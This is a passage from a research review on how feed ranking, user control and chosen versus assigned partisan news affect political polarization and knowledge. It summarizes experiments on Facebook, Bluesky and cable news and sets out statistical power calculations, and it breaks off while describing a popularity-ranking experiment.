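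People need less technical skill to build a feed when they can describe it in plain language, but they still have to work out what they want. Popowski and colleagues asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky. Some then answered questions generated by a language model about choices and awkward cases they might not have considered, such as whether a news feed should favor objective framing. Others revised their descriptions on their own.

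Among people who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to one built from their first description, 29% preferred the first version, and the rest were neutral. People who revised on their own split almost evenly between their two versions. The interview helped most when the first description had left out someone's particular preferences. If a user asks only for "important political news", the system has to decide what is important and which outlets to trust, which leaves much of the curation to the algorithm.

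In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan watched 17 people across two studies build Bluesky feeds using several kinds of control. People used broad settings to set a feed's general direction and filters to remove posts. In the first study, they nearly always created these filters right after seeing a post they didn't want. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and people cared more about being able to see what a control had done and undo mistakes.

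In the second study, seven of the ten participants found that the system had inferred the wrong reason for their quick reaction to a post. In a political feed, a liberal who hides a rude post by a conservative may object only to the rudeness, but if the system infers that the politics was the reason, it will show fewer posts by conservatives. After enough such reactions, the user could have a one-sided feed without having chosen one. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this, because participants picked their own topics and the samples were too small to measure political effects.

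### Does more control change polarization?

None of these experiments measured whether giving people control changed affective or issue polarization. Braghieri and colleagues measured which outlets people followed and visited, and how much they trusted and were satisfied with the news on Facebook. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues mainly measured exposure, and the studies of plain-language tools measured how well feeds matched people's wishes. Alqabandi and colleagues measured perceptions of posts and of the platform. Milli and colleagues asked how individual tweets made readers feel about their opponents, but did not give anyone a new feed and then survey their attitudes.

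Levy's earlier Facebook experiment, which found a 0.03 SD difference in affective polarization, comes closest to testing a free choice of slant, because people could decline the outlets he offered. But Levy decided which side's outlets to offer each person, so the result shows the effect of offering people outlets they can refuse, not how their attitudes would change if they chose the slant themselves.

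An effect as small as Levy's would also be hard to detect. By a standard calculation, an experiment that surveyed people once would need roughly 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 SD. Using earlier ratings from the same people would reduce that number. Braghieri and colleagues' main analysis had 1,554 people in four groups, so even with a feeling thermometer, they probably couldn't have distinguished an effect of that size from zero.

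## Does partisan content affect people differently when they chose it themselves?

Braghieri and colleagues' test of the one-click tool showed which news outlets people pick when offered control, but not how those picks affect their opinions. In most experiments that measure opinions, researchers decided what people saw. A few teams have compared the effects of partisan news that people chose with those of partisan news that researchers assigned to them. In these experiments, partisan content polarized people less when they could avoid it. There is much less evidence on whether choosing content makes it more persuasive.

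### Why an average can mislead

Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an early paper on experiments with a copy of YouTube, that experiments which assign content estimate the average effect of making everyone consume it. That average may not match the effect on any one person. Suppose a talk show argues for tax cuts, and of 1,000 people, 400 would choose to watch it and 600 would avoid it. Watching raises support for tax cuts by 6 points out of 100 among those who would choose the show, but lowers support by 4 points among those who would avoid it, because they get irritated and argue back. The average effect across all 1,000 people is zero.

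| Average support for tax cuts | 400 who would choose the show | 600 who would avoid it | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | 70 | 40 | 52 |
| Everyone has to watch | 76 | 36 | 52 |
| People choose | 76 | 40 | 54.4 |

A researcher who randomly assigned people to watch the show or no show would find an average effect of zero, even though the show changed the opinion of everyone who watched it. When people choose for themselves, support rises by 2.4 points because those who would have reacted against the show don't watch it.

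Comparing viewers with nonviewers would instead overstate the effect of watching, because 30 of the 36 points separating them under free choice were there before anyone watched.

### Adding the option to watch something else

In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels*, Arceneaux and Johnson (2012) argue that people who worry about Fox News and MSNBC forget how many other channels there are. In one week of January 2012, the four top-rated partisan shows on US cable television drew a combined audience of roughly 7.5 million viewers a day, compared with the about 130 million people who vote in national elections.

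In *Partisan Media Are Not Destroying America*, Arceneaux describes an experiment he ran with another political scientist on the 2010 health care debate. They randomly assigned some people to watch a political show from their own side, some to watch one from the other side, and some to watch only entertainment. Another group got a remote control and could switch freely among these programs. Having to watch either political show pushed liberals and conservatives further apart on questions such as whether to require people to buy insurance. The group with the remote control was much less polarized.

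Some of that difference arose simply because people with a remote control could skip the political shows. To find out whether viewers' preferences also mattered, Arceneaux and Johnson ran other experiments in which they asked people what they liked to watch before assigning them a program. In one about taxes on high earners, the political shows had a larger polarizing effect on people who preferred entertainment than on those who preferred news. The like-minded show had almost no effect on people who preferred news, but the opposing show did polarize them. Arceneaux and Johnson conclude that the people partisan news would influence most are also the most likely to avoid it.

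This argument depends on people being able to avoid politics. A television viewer can watch a cooking show all evening, but social media feeds mix partisan posts with holiday photos, so people who would never choose a political program still see some partisan posts.

### Asking people first, then assigning

*Persuading the enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined these approaches in a "preference-incorporating choice and assignment design". The study needed this design because it offered people three options.

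With only two options, researchers can work out the separate effects on people who would choose the show and people who would avoid it, without asking anyone's preferences. In the invented example, free choice raises average support by 2.4 points compared with no show, and 40% of people watch, so the effect on choosers must be 2.4 / 0.4 = 6 points. Making everyone watch then lowers the average by 2.4 points compared with free choice. The 60% who would have avoided the show account for the whole drop, so the effect on them is −2.4 / 0.6 = −4 points. The calculation assumes that each person reacts to the show the same way whether they chose it or were made to watch it.

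The calculation does not work with three options. If people can choose a conservative source, a liberal source or entertainment, the average for everyone assigned the liberal source combines the reactions of people who would have chosen the conservative source with those of people who would have chosen entertainment. The two groups' reactions cannot be separated using the averages alone.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues first asked 7,298 US adults whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions and distracting tasks, they randomly gave half of the participants a free choice among the three sources and assigned each of the others an article at random. The Food Network articles were about grocery shopping. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that Fox's argued against legalizing marijuana and MSNBC's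 argued for it. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana, and the researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (most in favor of legalization) to 1 (most opposed).

For each preference group, the effect of interest is a difference between two averages from the assigned half:

effect among people who prefer X = average opinion of those assigned Fox − average opinion of those assigned MSNBC

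Both averages include only people who said they preferred X.

When people could choose, 61% of Republicans picked Fox and 12% MSNBC, while 45% of Democrats picked MSNBC and 24% Fox. People who preferred and read Fox were 0.16 points (0.72 SD) more opposed to legalization than people who preferred and read MSNBC. The articles themselves had much smaller effects. The last column of the table is a conversion based on the published 0.72 SD figure.

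| Stated preference | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC | Approximate effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | +0.04 | 0.18 |
| Fox News | +0.035 | 0.16 |
| MSNBC | +0.018 (not significant) | 0.08 |

All three estimates are in the same direction, so there is no sign of choosers and avoiders moving in opposite directions as they do in the invented example. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that people who prefer entertainment are the easiest to persuade, but the estimates of 0.04 and 0.035 are too close to give that ranking much support. The ranking could still be right, because errors in stated preferences mix the groups and make real differences between them look smaller.

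The researchers also estimate that if the Fox and MSNBC audiences read each other's articles, the gap between them would shrink from 0.16 to 0.10. This conflicts with Arceneaux and Johnson's view that making people watch the other side hardens their opinions. The different materials used in the studies may explain the disagreement. Arceneaux and Johnson used opinionated television shows about health care and taxes, while De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues used edited articles about marijuana, an issue they picked partly because the parties weren't far apart on it. They found broadly similar patterns for charter schools, fracking and military strikes against the Islamic State, so the result isn't limited to marijuana.

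A bigger problem is that people don't always choose what they say they would. In the free-choice half, 81% to 84% of each group picked the source they had named earlier. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues used the mismatches to test how reliable their estimates were. When they assumed nothing about the people who switched, they could not rule out zero for any of the effects on opinions. The entertainment group's result loses statistical significance if people who say they prefer entertainment and people who would actually choose it differ in average opinion by as little as 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. The articles clearly persuaded some people, but the separate estimates for each kind of chooser depend heavily on assumptions about those who switched.

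### Who counts as a chooser?

In *Media Measurement Matters*, much of the same team (Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues) repeated the design in February 2018 with 3,513 US adults and articles about education policy. For most participants, they also had records of the websites visited in the previous month.

Records of the news pages people visited matched their stated preferences only loosely. By one measure, the political slant of the pages visited by people who preferred Fox and by people who preferred MSNBC overlapped by almost two-thirds. Who seemed persuadable also depended on how the researchers defined the partisan audience. The table compares people assigned a partisan article with people assigned an entertainment one.

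| How researchers defined the partisan audience | Effect of a like-minded article | Effect of an opposing article |
|---|---|---|
| Said they preferred Fox or MSNBC | None detectable | Small shifts toward the article, on the edge of significance |
| Visited news sites with a clear slant | Shift toward the article, clearer for liberals than for conservatives | None detectable |
| Read slanted "hard" news, such as politics | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

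On the stated measure, the other side seems able to persuade partisan audiences, but on the measure based on all news sites, their own side's articles seem to make them more partisan. Both results are uncertain because the 1,757 people in the assigned half were split across three sources and three preference groups, leaving about 200 per combination.

The browsing records give better support to Arceneaux and Johnson's claim about people who avoid news. The third of participants who spent the smallest share of their browsing on news moved toward whichever article they read, Fox or MSNBC. Heavier news readers did not detectably move in either direction.

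Wittenberg and colleagues treat browsing data as a way to avoid the weaknesses of surveys. These data show which sites people visit out of habit, including those they reach through a link or a search. But picking a source from a short menu is more like answering the survey question, so stated preferences may be more relevant for predicting who would use such a menu.

### Letting readers choose their source

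Another kind of experiment randomizes whether people get a choice, and lasts for more than one article. For *Selective Exposure and Political Polarization*, Jo (2019) built a news app in South Korea that gave each user an article about a political issue every day for about two weeks. Everyone received random articles for the first five days. Then some users could choose which news source their article came from, while others kept getting random ones. The app regularly asked users to mark their position on each issue with a slider, and Jo counted positions at the very ends of the scale as extreme.

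People who could choose their sources mostly picked ones that shared their politics, but people with no choice were more likely to end up with extreme positions, according to Northeastern University's *Social media echo chambers aren’t making the US more politically polarized*. Jo attributes this to familiarity. A liberal who reads a liberal newspaper every day knows roughly how it leans and can allow for that on a new topic, but doesn't have the same sense of how an unfamiliar conservative outlet leans.

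This is the opposite of what Sunstein's argument would predict, but the experiment is small. Of the more than 1,400 people who used the app, only 367 were in the comparison between groups. Among them, 228 had no choice, 97 chose sources by name, and 42 saw only where each source supposedly stood on the issue. A coding error placed nearly all sources close to the center, so those 42 people had little information to guide their choices. People who chose also got more like-minded articles and more familiar sources, so their lower rate of extreme positions could come from either of these or from the experience of choosing.

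*The Conditional Echo Chamber* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, is an observational study that followed the same Americans over time. People with more like-minded Twitter feeds became more polarized on economic inequality, but not on racism, immigration or climate change. The thesis attributes this to politicians, since inequality was the only one of the four issues on which the language of Democrats and Republicans in Congress was both far apart and still diverging. That is plausible, but the people with one-sided feeds had chosen them and might have become more polarized anyway.

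### Why would choosing matter?

Partisan content might affect people differently when they choose it themselves, for at least three reasons. They may already agree with it, so it has little room to change their views. They may pay closer attention to it, which should make it more persuasive. Or choosing a source may make them feel committed to it and therefore inclined to take its side.

The best-supported explanation is that people already agreed with the outlet they chose. People who chose Fox and people who chose MSNBC differed by 0.16 points in their opinions on marijuana, while assigning people one outlet's article instead of the other's changed opinions by at most 0.04 points. Most of the gap must have existed before they read anything, though years of partisan media may have helped create it.

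To test for commitment, researchers need to compare people with the same preference who read the same thing, some by choice and others because it was assigned to them. In De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues' data, people assigned the source they had said they preferred ended up with about the same average opinions as people who chose it freely, so choosing seems to have added little or no persuasion. This is a weak test, though, because both groups had named their favorite source earlier in the same survey, and picking one article from three takes little commitment.

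In *The Consequences of Forced Versus Selected Political Media Exposure* (2019), 1,967 US adults stated their preferences in one session and read or viewed content in another. They reacted differently to content they were assigned than to content they selected, in some cases even when the assigned content was exactly what they preferred. So the act of choosing can itself affect people's reactions. This fits Alqabandi and colleagues' finding that people became more satisfied with a platform when it offered them a filter, even though the posts stayed the same. However, people can react differently to an article without changing their opinion of its subject.

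None of these experiments varied attention separately from preference, so they can't show how much attention matters. They may also underestimate its effect, because someone who has agreed to take part in a survey will probably read an assigned article fairly carefully, and Broockman and Kalla paid their CNN viewers to pass quizzes. Outside an experiment, people who didn't choose an article can stop after the headline.

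## What does each kind of curation do to political knowledge?

People may learn that something happened from the headline alone. In experiments on social media, people have gained or lost this kind of knowledge without a detectable change in how they feel about the other party. They usually knew more about current events when they saw more news, whether from friends' posts or from accounts they followed. But the gains and losses were small, probably too small for some quizzes to detect.

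### A Facebook feed without reshared posts

About a quarter of the posts people saw on Facebook in 2020 were reshares, meaning posts that someone had passed on (R Street, *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*). Resharing is how posts go viral, so critics suspect that it spreads false and inflammatory material. The researchers who ran the chronological-feed experiment tested this in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). For three months around the 2020 election, they removed all reshares from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users and left a control group's feeds unchanged.

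People whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news, and the share of their feeds from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. The political balance of their sources hardly changed. Iyer reports that like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of posts to 51.1%, and opposing sources from 20.7% to 19.7%. Time on Facebook fell by only about 5%.

The researchers predicted that removing reshares would reduce both polarization and knowledge. They detected no change in affective or issue polarization, but people without reshares knew less about recent news. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the study's lead author, Andrew Guess, explains that reshares spread some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing them all therefore left people less informed on balance.

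This loss is clear only among the people who took part. The researchers also weighted their results to represent Facebook users in general, counting volunteers from underrepresented groups more heavily. This weighting makes estimates noisier, which left the researchers unsure whether the loss would extend to all users. Seeing fewer untrustworthy posts did not detectably change which factual claims people judged to be accurate.

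### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

A more drastic way to change what people see is to pay them to leave a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) did this in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. The rest got $25 to stay away for one week, so that both groups went through the same procedure, and so the results show the effect of five additional weeks away.

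Some people logged back in, but the larger payment still cut daily use by about 83%. Allcott and colleagues scaled up their estimates to show the effect of staying off completely among people who would leave for $150. This makes their estimates somewhat larger than intention-to-treat effects. For example, an average difference of 0.08 SD between the two groups becomes about 0.10 SD when divided by 0.83.

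In the quiz's three parts, people had to answer questions about the candidates' policy positions, identify which recent news events had really happened, and tell true statements from misinformation then in circulation. The table shows the effects of leaving Facebook.

| Outcome | Effect in SD |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news events | −0.098 |
| Telling true statements from misinformation | +0.042 (not significant) |
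| All three parts of the quiz combined | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 (not significant) |
| Issue polarization | Between −0.04 and +0.04 (not significant) |

The loss of news knowledge is nearly a fifth as large as the gap between people with and without a college degree. People who left Facebook were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they were less likely to believe the false claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The overall improvement in spotting misinformation is statistically significant when tested alone, but not after correcting for the number of tests.

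People who left Facebook didn't replace it with better sources of news. The control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app, while those who left spent about one extra minute a day on news apps and ten extra minutes on other social media. They reported getting political information slightly less often overall, including from television. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on knowledge or on either kind of polarization.

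*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott and others, 2020) found a sharper trade-off in an earlier, much smaller experiment with 2,897 people. In the period before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook made people less informed about the news but also reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

In 2018, people who left Facebook were less informed but also less divided on policy. The larger 2020 experiment gives much less support to the idea that people must give up knowledge to become less polarized. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differed because political news and opinion were so abundant during a presidential election that leaving one platform mattered less, or because the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2020 results suggest a different trade-off, this one within political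 knowledge, since people who stayed on Facebook heard about more real events but may also have believed more false claims.

### Following two news accounts

People might avoid that second trade-off by adding reliable news to the feeds they already use. To test this, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany in March 2024 to follow two accounts on either Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks, with notifications on. A random half got news accounts, and the control group got accounts about topics such as cooking, cinema or art. The German news accounts belonged to two national newspapers. The French ones belonged to the public broadcaster France Info and to Hugo Décrypte, a popular news influencer whose coverage resembles that of mainstream outlets.

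The people who followed news accounts gained 0.12 more correct answers on a current affairs quiz than the control group (0.07 SD), or about one extra correct answer for every eight people. They also became more aware of true news stories and 0.06 SD better at telling true stories from false ones. They got better at this because they believed more true stories, while their belief in false ones did not detectably change. Their trust in the news rose by 0.13 SD.

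Participants' feelings toward political parties, and toward the sides in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, did not detectably change. They were better informed but did not feel better informed. This is some evidence against the worry that news on social media makes people feel knowledgeable without teaching them anything.

Notifications may explain much of the gain in knowledge. About 88% of participants followed both accounts, but only 48% showed that they had turned on notifications for both. Those who complied fully gained 0.21 more correct answers than similar people in the control group, while those who followed the accounts without notifications had no significant gains. Altay and colleagues caution that this evidence is preliminary. People chose whether to turn notifications on, and those willing to get news alerts may differ from those willing to get recipe alerts.

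If notifications matter, people may learn little from following an account on a platform that rarely shows them that account's posts. Altay and colleagues expect weaker results on TikTok, for example, where people mostly use a feed that gives little priority to the accounts they follow.

### Who learns when there is more to choose from?

Altay and colleagues gave people an incentive to follow the news, which many people don't do on their own. At the start of the experiment, 62% of those in the WhatsApp part said they never got news there. Writing in the era of cable television, the political scientist Markus Prior argued in *News vs Entertainment* (2005) that more media choice widens the gap in political knowledge between people who like news and people who prefer entertainment.

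In the early decades of American television, viewers had little to watch in the early evening except the news. The three network newscasts had a combined market share of almost 90%, according to a passage from Prior's paper quoted in Kling's *Media and Political Engagement*. Prior attributed this more to a lack of alternatives than to an interest in politics. By 2005, the average viewer could choose from about 100 channels, as he notes in *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, and some carried news all day. This let news fans watch more news than ever and entertainment fans avoid it completely.

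This would explain why average political knowledge in the US stayed about the same while the supply of political information grew enormously. Suppose half the population likes news and answers 60% of political questions correctly, while the other half prefers entertainment and answers 50%. If cable raises the first group to 70% and lowers the second to 40%, the average is still 55%, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 30.

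Prior tested the argument with a representative survey of the media preferences of 2,358 US residents. A preference for news over entertainment predicted knowledge and voter turnout more strongly among people with greater media choice, and both cable and the internet widened the gaps between those who preferred news and those who preferred entertainment. This fits his account well, but people chose whether to get cable or go online, and those who did may have differed from others in ways that affected what they learned.

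While Sunstein feared one-sided news, Prior (2007) argued in a newspaper article, *So much news, so few fans*, that the danger for entertainment fans is that they won't know who partisan commentators are, rather than that the commentators will win them over. He also thought these fans were more likely to stop voting than to vote for extremists.

Later evidence from social media is mixed on whether feeds narrow this gap or widen it. Facebook users in 2020 saw political news partly because their friends reshared it, so some people who would never have watched a newscast probably saw it anyway. The experiments on reshares and on leaving Facebook both suggest that people learned from such posts. But Altay and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that found no association between social media use and political learning in observational studies, and only small gains in experiments.

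Engagement ranking could also recreate the problem that Prior described. Altay and colleagues point to a feedback loop in which platforms give news low priority, and people see less of it and then look for it less. When they wrote, Instagram and Threads did not recommend news unless users opted in, a default that suits people who want to avoid it.

The main results of these experiments are averages, so they don't show whether news fans or entertainment fans learned more. Researchers could test this directly by assigning people to feeds with different amounts of news and comparing the effects on each group's knowledge. If entertainment fans learned at least as much as news fans, a feed with more news by default could narrow the knowledge gap between them.

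### Amount, quality or slant?

The amount of news people see explains most of these results. Knowledge fell when researchers removed reshares or paid people to leave Facebook, and rose when people followed news accounts. The amount people see also helps explain why a chronological feed did not detectably change knowledge. That feed had a larger share of political posts, but people spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, so the number of political posts they saw probably changed little.

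The quality of news seems to matter more for false beliefs. People who left Facebook lost contact with both real news and misinformation, and they became less likely both to know about real events and to believe some false claims. When Altay and colleagues added only reliable news, true beliefs increased and false ones stayed about the same. They conclude that giving people more reliable news could be more effective than protecting them from unreliable news, which most people rarely see. This conclusion is reasonable, but they did not test the two approaches against each other.

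The depth of coverage may matter too. Some scholars hoped that *soft news*, which mixes politics with entertainment, would inform people who avoid ordinary news. In *Any Good News in Soft News?*, Prior found very limited evidence that people learned from it. But short posts can evidently teach something, since the accounts people learned from in Altay and colleagues' experiment posted mostly images and videos on Instagram.

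Slant is the weakest of the three explanations. Removing reshares left people knowing less, even though it barely changed the political balance of their feeds. Altay and colleagues chose nonpartisan outlets, so slant can't explain their participants' gains either. Slant may still affect which facts people learn. When Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment watched CNN, they heard about events that Fox had mostly left out, which seems to have changed what they learned. No experiment here varied amount, quality and slant separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

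### What a quiz can miss

People can learn a lot from a feed without scoring higher on a quiz about other events. Even when the quiz covers some of the same news, the measured effect can be small. Suppose a treatment gives people news relevant to two of ten questions and raises the chance of a correct answer on each of those two by 10 percentage points. The average score then rises by only 2 points. If the standard deviation (SD) is 25 points, that is an effect of 0.08 SD, which a small experiment would probably miss.

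Altay and colleagues dealt with this by adding four questions to the second survey about events from the two weeks between surveys, so participants couldn't have known the answers beforehand. They found no new false stories circulating in those two weeks, so they used older ones, which the news accounts had less reason to mention. The lack of change in false beliefs is therefore weaker evidence than the gain in true ones. Allcott and colleagues, by contrast, took their false claims from stories that circulated widely while people were off Facebook.

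Adding news to feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no detectable effect on knowledge, which may partly be because the quiz didn't match the added posts. Stray and colleagues chose posts to fit each user's interests but gave everyone the same quiz on leading political headlines. Many of the added posts may have been about other subjects, and participants could have heard about the biggest stories elsewhere. News also made up at most 15% of the altered feed, and participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day in the browser, so they may have seen little more than a minute of news a day.

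Combining different kinds of knowledge into one score can also hide an effect. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who left Facebook knew less about the news but may have become better at spotting misinformation. These changes partly canceled out in the combined score, so judging by that score alone, leaving Facebook made little difference to what people knew.

Guessing is another source of error. Altay and colleagues invented a story about a Brazilian system for detecting illegal deforestation, and 14% of participants said they had heard of it. The researchers used these answers to adjust for people's tendency to claim familiarity with stories they had never seen. Even then, the questions measure whether people know what happened but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how well people understand it. Someone could correctly answer that Barrett had joined the Supreme Court without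 knowing what the Court does.

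## What can small effects in short experiments tell us about a whole society?

A badly matched quiz can hide a small gain in knowledge, and effects on polarization are just as easy to miss. The news outlets in Levy's experiment and the new rankings tested by Stray and colleagues each changed affective polarization by about 0.03 SD. Both experiments lasted months and involved a tiny fraction of the platforms' users. Critics worry about the effect of many years of ranked feeds on a whole country. Some researchers take the experiments as evidence that this effect is small too, while others argue that such experiments can't measure it.

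### How many people does it take to detect a small effect?

*Power* is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result when an effect of a certain size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance threshold. To detect an effect of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.03 SD, n is about 17,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

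Asking people the same questions before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in their answers is there from the start. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the number needed falls to 1 − r² times the original. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%, or about 6,300 people per group.

| People per group | Detectable effect, no baseline survey | Detectable effect, baseline correlated at 0.8 | Largest effect a result of exactly zero leaves plausible, with that baseline |
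|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.07 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 6,300 | 0.05 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 17,400 | 0.03 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.01 SD |

If thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 40 degrees, a null result from 500 people per group is compatible with an effect of almost 3 degrees. That is larger than the effect either re-ranking team found, so a null result from a study of this size is little evidence about whether feeds matter.

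Small experiments can also overestimate effects. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a calmer feed warmed people's feelings by 2.1 degrees, with a margin of error of about 2 degrees. If the true effect were 1 degree, an experiment with that margin of error could produce a statistically significant result only if its estimate were roughly twice the true effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the finding, because their other experiment found that a more hostile feed cooled people's feelings, but both estimates could still be too large.

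### The case that the effects really are small

The biggest experiments can detect very small effects. Nyhan and colleagues had about 11,700 people per group and could detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 SD, yet removing a third of people's like-minded posts produced no detectable change. Two of the explanations they suggest support the view that feeds have little influence. One is that partisan news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of where people get information. The other is that persuasion is difficult, perhaps especially during a heated presidential election. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* places similar findings about false beliefs in a "minimal effects" tradition that is much older than social media.

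Treatments designed specifically to reduce hostility don't achieve much either. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined results from 25 studies of 77 treatments, such as correcting people's misperceptions of the other party or showing them calls for civility from party leaders. On average, the treatments improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three-quarters of that improvement disappeared within a week and nearly all of it within two, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025).

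Holliday and colleagues then tried to make the improvement larger or longer-lasting. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000 people, they repeated treatments over time as "booster shots". Neither approach worked substantially better than a single treatment. The sociologist Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, thinks we should expect this. Political attitudes form early and stay close to a personal baseline, so a brief treatment probably just brings certain considerations to mind for a while.

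Stray and colleagues reply that a ranking is different because a platform can apply it to everyone and leave it running. They suspect the effect had levelled off by their final survey, at least three months in, because industry experience suggests users adjust to a new algorithm in about that time. But people may get used to a feed well before their feelings about a political party stop changing.

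How quickly feelings fade also determines how much a long treatment can add to a short one. Suppose each week on a calmer feed warms people by 2.1 degrees, and a fraction f of the accumulated warmth remains from one week to the next. The total approaches 2.1 / (1 − f). If a quarter remains, as in the meta-analysis, the limit is 2.8 degrees, and people reach nearly all of that within three weeks. If 90% remains, the total reaches about 16 degrees after three months and eventually 21. No feed experiment that ran for months has found an effect close to 16 degrees, though none of them tested Piccardi and colleagues' treatment for that long. If feelings fade as fast as the meta-analysis suggests, a short experiment is a reasonable guide to a long one.

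The history of polarization is also evidence against blaming feeds for most of it. According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarization in the US has risen by an average of about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the rise began long before ranked feeds existed.

### The case that short experiments miss the important effects

Most of these experiments removed or reduced something that people had used for years, so they would miss any effect that outlasts its cause, as the effect of X's algorithm may. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) call this problem *hysteresis*. They compare it to testing the language app Duolingo by asking longtime users to stop for a week, which would barely reduce their fluency.

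Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure effects that accumulated over years. They checked whether the results differed by how long people had been on Facebook and found no differences. This shows only that newer and older users responded similarly to the altered feed, not how polarized they would have been without Facebook.

A short experiment could miss even a very important effect. Suppose ranked feeds caused the entire recent rise in polarization of 0.6 degrees a year, and that leaving them stops the rise without reversing it. After three months, people who left would be 0.15 degrees less polarized than people who stayed, or about 0.004 SD. Detecting that difference would take about 1.1 million people per group, or 400,000 with a good baseline survey. Every experiment on feeds so far would have produced a null result. A precise null result after three months therefore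 can't rule out that feeds caused the rise, though this doesn't make it likely that they did.

These experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals but not those of their friends. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a nationwide Facebook experiment in which users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

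Multiplying every effect by five or six would be a mistake, though. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up during the 2012 election, found that each close friend who saw the message in a banner raised a person's likelihood of voting by about 0.10%. When the message appeared in friends' feeds instead, the estimated spillover was close to zero.

Spillovers can enlarge or shrink an effect. Suppose a calmer feed directly warms each user by 1 degree. Each degree of warming among a user's friends also makes their posts friendlier, which warms the user by another 0.3 degrees. If everyone gets the new feed, the total effect x satisfies x = 1 + 0.3x, so it is about 1.4 degrees. If other people's reactions instead cool the user by 0.3 degrees for every degree of warming, the total is about 0.8 degrees.

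### How creators might respond

People who post to earn money or win votes may matter more than friends, because they have a reason to write whatever the ranking rewards. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a loop in which an algorithm promotes posts that get engagement, and creators respond by making more emotional or sensational ones. Stray and colleagues hope the same kind of loop can encourage constructive posts. They argue that if the main platforms rewarded such posts, journalists and politicians might start writing them, and the total effect would be larger than the one the study measured.

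Creators could also respond in ways that defeat the purpose. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement by investing in quality, tricks such as clickbait, or both. In this model, creators who use more tricks also tend to invest more in quality, a pattern also found in Twitter data. Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the average quality of what users see. An experiment that only hid clickbait from a fixed set of posts would not measure this effect.

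Having more participants wouldn't solve the problem. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced some users' ranked feeds with randomly picked posts on a platform with about 200 million users. Although the control group alone had 6 million people, the experiment didn't change creators' incentives.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the flaws in these experiments mostly to push estimates toward zero. That is plausible for the effects of years of past use and of friends passing on posts they found through a ranked feed, but less convincing for creators, who could strengthen or reverse a change. Physicists and social scientists have built many models of how opinions spread, but researchers are still working to connect them more closely to data, according to *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). For now, the models are more useful for exploring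 what could happen than for estimating how large the effect would be.

### Rankings that learn from other people

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested part of this loop directly in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They built a website that showed people ten news articles about the same event, labelled by political side. Participants clicked on one and then said whether they would like or share it on social media. Each participant did this for gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

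In May and June 2025, 432 people used the site with the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%. People clicked on articles that matched their position more often than chance would predict. Those with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

The researchers then updated the ranking as people used it, so each of 1,534 new participants saw an order shaped by earlier participants' choices. The neutral version had one ranking for everyone and counted only clicks. The other version had separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people, and counted a like or share as 100 extra clicks.

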